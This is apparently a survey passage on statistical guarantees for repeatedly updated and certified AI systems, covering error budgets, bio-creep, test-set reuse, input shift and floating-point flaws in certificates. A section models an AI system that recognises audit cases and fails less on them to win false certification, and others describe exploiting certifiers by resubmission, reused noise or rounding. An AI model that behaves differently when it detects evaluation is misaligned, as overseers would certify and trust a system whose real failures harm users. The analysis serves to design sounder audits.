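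Dubey and Huo tested the monitor on stored scores from the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.025 for each budget. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 queries in all 210 runs with a harmful change in the questions, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. When they replaced the model with a smaller one, the miss rate was 0.089 with new calibration data but 0.154 with the old model's scores, so a certificate for one version cannot cover its replacement.

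### Bio-creep in medical software

Regulators faced a related problem before these methods existed. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) studied rules that would let a manufacturer update approved diagnostic software automatically. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each later change separately.

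A new version often has to show only that it is not much worse than the current one. If the permitted loss is 5 percentage points and each version is 2 points worse than the last, every comparison is within the margin, but after ten updates the classifier is 20 points worse than the original. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. It can happen even if no test gives a false result, so a smaller error level does not prevent it.

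Feng and colleagues simulated classifiers with two measures of performance: sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. A new version could be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. They compared six policies:

| Policy | When it approves a new version |
|---|---|
| Blind | Always |
| Reset | If it is acceptable compared with the latest approved version, at level 0.05 |
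| Baseline | If it is acceptable compared with the original version, at level 0.05 |
| BAC | If it is acceptable compared with every approved version so far, with at most 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time points |
| BABR | As for BAC, but clear improvements earn budget back |
| Fixed | Never |

In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one measure by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that worsened alternated. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset consistently allowed bio-creep, while BAC and BABR controlled it by comparing each proposal with every earlier version.

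Baseline did badly when proposals first improved and then alternately declined and improved, because once the software was far better than the original, a new version could lose most of that gain and still pass. Reset had the best average performance in this case because it tested at a higher level than BAC and BABR. When every proposal was a large improvement, the stricter policies were slower, and the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by an average of 4 points.

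BAC with a window of 15 time points does not give a lifetime guarantee, because the operator gets budget back when old tests leave the window. The expected number of bad approvals could reach about two over ten successive windows. An unlimited window would give a lifetime guarantee, but later updates would have little chance of approval. Feng and colleagues conclude that automatic approval cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic updates in between.

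*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing each version with a fixed reference on the abilities the operator wants to protect. To replace the reference, the operator has to run a "bridge test" against the old one, with its own share of the error budget and its own permitted loss. If the permitted loss is 2 points for each of five bridge tests and 5 points for the current version, the total decline from the original reference is at most 15 points. The operator therefore has to limit the sum of the permitted losses as well as the sum of the error levels.

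### Proofs, simulations and real use

The lifetime guarantees for continual validation, Dejavu, the Statistical Gödel Machine and certified refresh are proved mathematically, but most of the experiments are too small to check them. In the drug studies, none of the 20 runs of continual validation deployed a version above the limit. At 95 percent confidence, this rules out only failure probabilities above about 14 percent, while the proof guarantees at most 0.5 percent. Ten rounds are also weak evidence about a lifetime with hundreds of updates. Wu and colleagues' simulations, with 2,000 sequences each, are a better check on a budget of 0.05, although each sequence was only 40 rounds long.

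All the tests of error control used simulated or stored data. The two attempts on ImageNet actually trained and replaced a classifier, but they had no users, and a single run cannot show how often errors occur. Sun and colleagues say a fuller version of their drug-study agent keeps changing under continual validation, but they report no error rates from its use in real studies.

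## What can make the lifetime figure wrong when the sums are right?

The lifetime figure can be wrong even when the operator divides the budget correctly, because every guarantee so far depends on conditional validity. This means that each error level must hold given everything that happened earlier, and the operator must fix it before seeing the data it applies to. The levels may depend on earlier results if they add up to at most B whatever those results are.

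Dubey and Huo turn this condition into a sequence of steps that an outsider can audit. The operator chooses the next configuration and its error level, and only then draws the calibration data. The operator must set the threshold and the allowance before the next query arrives.

### How ordinary shortcuts break the condition

Suppose a team has an error budget of 0.05 for ten certification attempts, or 0.005 each. It runs 50 tests but records only ten, including any that passed. If all 50 versions exceed the permitted error rate and each passes independently with probability 0.005, the chance that at least one passes is 22 percent, although the recorded total is still 0.05.

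Choosing a level after seeing the results is just as harmful. Suppose an operator computes p-values for ten claims and gives the whole 0.05 to the claim with the smallest p-value. The levels still add up to 0.05, but if all ten claims are false and their p-values are independent and evenly distributed, there is a 40 percent chance that the smallest is at or below 0.05.

Retries can make the lifetime figure wrong if the operator counts images instead of runs. At α = 0.001, an image just below the required radius gets a false certificate about once in 1,000 runs. A user who can submit it 1,000 times therefore has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one false certificate. Storing the refusal doesn't help much, because the user can change one pixel slightly and submit what looks like a new image. Every run counts as a decision, so one persistent user can use up the error budget meant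 for everyone. A separate budget for each account would limit this, unless the user opens more accounts.

Stopping a fixed-size test early also raises the error probability. At a level of 0.001, a certifier can establish a share above 0.99 with 688 noisy copies that all agree, or with 920 copies of which at most one disagrees. Either test is valid if the operator fixes the number of copies in advance. If the certifier instead checks at 688 and continues to 920 when the first check fails, the probability of a false certificate at a true share of exactly 0.99 rises to about 0.0017. If it checks after every copy, with no limit on the number of copies, it is certain to issue a false certificate eventually. An operator who wants to stop early needs an anytime-valid bound or has to divide the level among the checks.

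### Reusing a test set

Continual validation avoids reusing data by simulating new datasets for every proposal, but new data are expensive when the test needs human labels. In *RubricWorld*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model to grade student answers and repeatedly edit its written scoring rules. They certify each edit on answers that no earlier round used for certification. Their guarantee still covers only a single edit, and they note that a guarantee across rounds would require dividing the error level further.

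A test set gives a valid estimate for a classifier that the developer chose without looking at the test set. Once the developer has seen a result, that result can influence the next version, which may then improve on the test examples without improving on the population.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that using test data to choose a classifier can inflate its measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test (holdout) examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63 percent on both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50 percent on new data.

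The selection rule explains the size of this error. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by chance, with an average correlation of about 0.015 in the test set. Each is almost useless alone, but together they shift the classifier's score by about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough for 63 percent accuracy.

The paper's remedy is a reusable holdout, an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the test set:

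1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The algorithm compares its average on the training set with its average on the test set. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, which reveals only that they roughly agree.
3. Otherwise it returns the test average with added noise and deducts one from an overfitting budget. When this budget runs out, it stops answering.

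With the reusable holdout, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted to the test set. When some attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The proof for the reusable holdout assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the population and that few of the analyst's questions overfit the training data. It also requires far more data than the experiment used, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge. By their formula, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence and an overfitting budget of ten, takes about 69 million test examples. Drawing a new test set for each question would take only about 2.1 million in total. The reusable holdout needs less data only for very long sequences of questions. For a million questions, it needs about 112 million examples, while new test sets need 3.5 billion. *The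 Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, notes that the number of bad hypotheses the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the test set's size.

### Counting the versions a developer could have submitted

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for smaller test sets, such as those in medicine. The developer learns only whether each version passed, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 2^T − 1 over T tests. The test data influence which of these versions the developer reaches, but not what each one is, so a union bound over all of them covers any path the developer takes.

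For 15 tests this means 32,767 possible versions. With a total error of 0.1, an equal split gives each version a level of about 0.000003, compared with 0.0067 for each test if the operator had 15 new test sets. If the sample needed grows in proportion to ln(1/α), the reused set has to be about two and a half times as large as each new one, which is still much less data than 15 separate sets.

Feng and colleagues gain power by passing an approved version's level on to the versions that could follow it, as in online fallback. One variant also uses the correlation between successive versions. In another, the developer files an exact plan for future updates, and the tests are more powerful the more closely the real updates resemble the plan.

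In the first simulation, a developer tried to exploit a test set of 100 examples by submitting 50 changes, all of which made the model worse. When every test had a level of 0.1, at least one bad change passed in 75 percent of runs. By the end, the tests indicated an improvement of at least 0.02 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, although the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. Reusing the test set was not the only problem, because the error level was also not divided among the tests. All the corrected methods kept the probability of approving any bad change within 10 percent.

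In a second simulation, the developer retrained a model on new data and had 15 tests on the same 800 examples. On average, the developer got two updates approved under the equal split, 4.5 when levels were passed on, and 5 and 5.5 under the two variants. The average AUC of the final approved model was 0.75 under the equal split and 0.80 with the filed plan. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records used to predict dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

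The guarantee requires the operator to fix the number of tests in advance and to reveal only pass or fail. It also assumes that the test examples are independent draws from the population the classifier will be used on.

### When the inputs change

A bound on the error rate ε applies to an average over a population of inputs, so it can become false when the mix of inputs changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose an image classifier fails on 1 percent of daytime photographs and 12 percent of night photographs. If 10 percent of the photographs are taken at night, the overall failure rate is 2.1 percent. If that share rises to 50 percent, the failure rate rises to 6.5 percent, above a limit of 5 percent.

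deVadoss gives a general bound on this effect. The failure rate changes by at most the fraction of traffic that moves from one type of input to another, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. In the example, 40 percent of the traffic moves and the rates differ by 11 points, so the bound is 4.4 points, exactly the increase that occurs. An operator can use the bound only with some limit on how far the traffic will shift. Monitoring can detect a shift, but only after some of the errors have happened.

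An average can also hide a small group for whom the system works badly from the start. In another of deVadoss's calculations, the system fails on 15 percent of cases in a group that makes up 1 percent of traffic, and on 2 percent of all other cases. The average error rate is 2.13 percent, so an audit of 400 cases has an 85 percent chance of certifying the system against a 5 percent limit. That certificate is correct for the average but does not limit the error rate in the small group. An audit drawn from ordinary traffic would need about 31,200 cases to certify a group of that size with reasonable power if its error rate were acceptable.

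An adversary can do more damage than drift. Even if a classifier errs on only 0.1 percent of inputs, someone who finds one misclassified image can submit it repeatedly and get a wrong answer every time. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee also averages over inputs.

Randomized smoothing avoids this weakness because its sampling guarantee holds for any input fixed before the certifier draws its noise. A change in traffic may produce more abstentions or more wrong labels, but it cannot raise the probability of a false certificate above α.

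If noise is reused, the lifetime figure may not hold against an adversary. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, suggest drawing the noise once and applying it to every image in a dataset to save time. Each certificate remains valid, and the union bound still covers a list of images chosen beforehand, although the failures are no longer independent. But in a deployment, users can choose images after seeing the results for earlier ones. An attacker who obtains the noise can search offline for a borderline image that this noise certifies falsely. At α = 0.001, that might take about 1,000 tries, and the image would then be falsely certified every time it was submitted.

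### Systems that recognise an audit

A system may also be able to tell test inputs from real traffic even when the two look similar. Voráček and Hein cite the diesel scandal, in which car manufacturers' software detected laboratory tests and lowered emissions during them. deVadoss calculated how much a similar ability would distort the certification of an AI system.

In his model, an auditor tests 400 cases and certifies the system if at most 11 fail, which corresponds to a limit of 5 percent and an error level of 0.025. The system recognises each audit case with a certain probability, and its failure rate on recognised cases is 60 percent lower. The resulting probabilities of false certification are:

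| True failure rate | Recognises no audit cases | Recognises half | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 12.2% |

A system that fails on 6 percent of real cases fails on only 2.4 percent of audit cases if it recognizes all of them. A larger audit makes the problem worse because it measures the 2.4 percent more precisely, so the auditor certifies the system more often. A smaller error level gives little protection, because a level strict enough to reject this system would also reject systems that really do fail on only 2.4 percent of cases.

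As a remedy, deVadoss proposes drawing the audit secretly from real traffic. Before the first query arrives, the auditor chooses at random which queries to examine and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a coded record that hides the selection but prevents the auditor from changing it later. After the system has answered, the auditor judges the selected answers and reveals the list. The system cannot treat the audited queries differently, so at a true failure rate of 6 percent the probability of false certification returns to 0.2 percent.

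This works only if someone independent can judge real answers afterwards and the system cannot see which queries are under review. The system also has to handle real queries before the audit is complete, so its failures during that period affect real users. deVadoss's figures are calculated from a model, not measured on an actual system.

### Splitting a deployment to reset the budget

A company can also weaken the guarantee by changing what counts as one deployment. Suppose it registers the same service separately in 20 regions, each with a lifetime budget of 0.05. Each region's guarantee may be sound, but the budgets add up to 1, so the union bound gives no useful limit for the company as a whole. If each region uses its full budget and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one region receives a false certificate is 64 percent.

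deVadoss therefore proposes that the regulator set one budget for the whole firm. As in a weighted Bonferroni split, the firm may divide it among its deployments in any proportions that it fixes in advance. With a total of 0.05, an equal division among the 20 regions gives each a budget of 0.0025. The regulator, or the platform that enforces the rule, has to know which firm stands behind each deployment, and subsidiaries could make that difficult.

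### Rounding errors in certificates

The proofs behind certificates treat numbers as exact, but computers usually store them in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that the resulting rounding errors can make even a deterministic certificate false. For example, if the computer rounds up the radius for a classifier with a flat boundary, an input slightly inside the certified radius can lie across the boundary.

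Their attack moves the input towards the boundary by the certified radius and then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. It found violations for more than half of randomly generated linear classifiers, and in up to 15 percent of attempts on a neural network certified by a verifier. These figures count a change as within the radius if its length, as computed by ordinary floating-point software, is within the radius. When a guaranteed upper limit on the length was used instead, the attack still sometimes succeeded, but less often.

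Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues could still attack some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every calculation, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The certifier then reports the lower limit of the radius.

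In smoothing, rounding can reveal which image the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the input is unchanged. Noisy copies of the value 210/255 almost always come back unchanged, but only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0 do. With 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certified a radius of at least 1.26 around 210/255, even though the value 0, only 0.82 away, gets the other label. Repeating the certification with new noise does not help, because the error comes from rounding, not an unlucky sample.

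They extended the trick to a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each of which had a differently labelled image within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images could combine this classifier with a normal one and get impressive certificates. For the ordinary networks they tested, though, correcting the arithmetic barely changed the results.

Voráček and Hein's repair draws the noisy pixel values directly from a list of whole steps, using random integers and high-precision thresholds. On CIFAR-10, certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when the noise was reused. With new noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds, and on ImageNet it took 129 seconds instead of 8.65. They regard the slower sampling as an implementation issue, but for now an operator who faces adaptive attackers has to accept it.

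### A fault shared by every certificate

Even sound arithmetic leaves the possibility of a bug in the certifier. Let q be the probability that the software contains a fault that makes certificates false. By the union bound, the lifetime error probability is then at most

q + α_1 + … + α_N.

Suppose the operator issues a million certificates at an error level of 10⁻¹⁵ each. The sampling errors contribute at most 10⁻⁹. If q is one in a million, the total is 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, and the possible fault accounts for 99.9 percent of it. For this q and a million decisions, sampling levels much below 10⁻¹² therefore bring little benefit.

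The fault counts only once because all the certificates share the same software. A fault that can occur separately in each run has to be counted each time. Voráček and Hein's repaired sampler can have this kind of fault. With 64-bit random integers, the chance that at least one pixel value in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image is not an exact sample is at most about 4 in a million. If the certifier ignored this and drew new noise for every image, these chances could add up to about 4 over a million certificates, which would make the bound vacuous. The certifier can avoid the problem by detecting any doubtful copy and counting it against the guessed class.

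For ordinary bugs, the operator has no comparable calculation and must estimate q from proofs, reviews and the care that went into the software. An estimate of one in a million would be very optimistic for most programs. If engineers are 99 percent sure that the certifier has no such fault, the remaining 1 percent is ten times a lifetime budget of 0.001.
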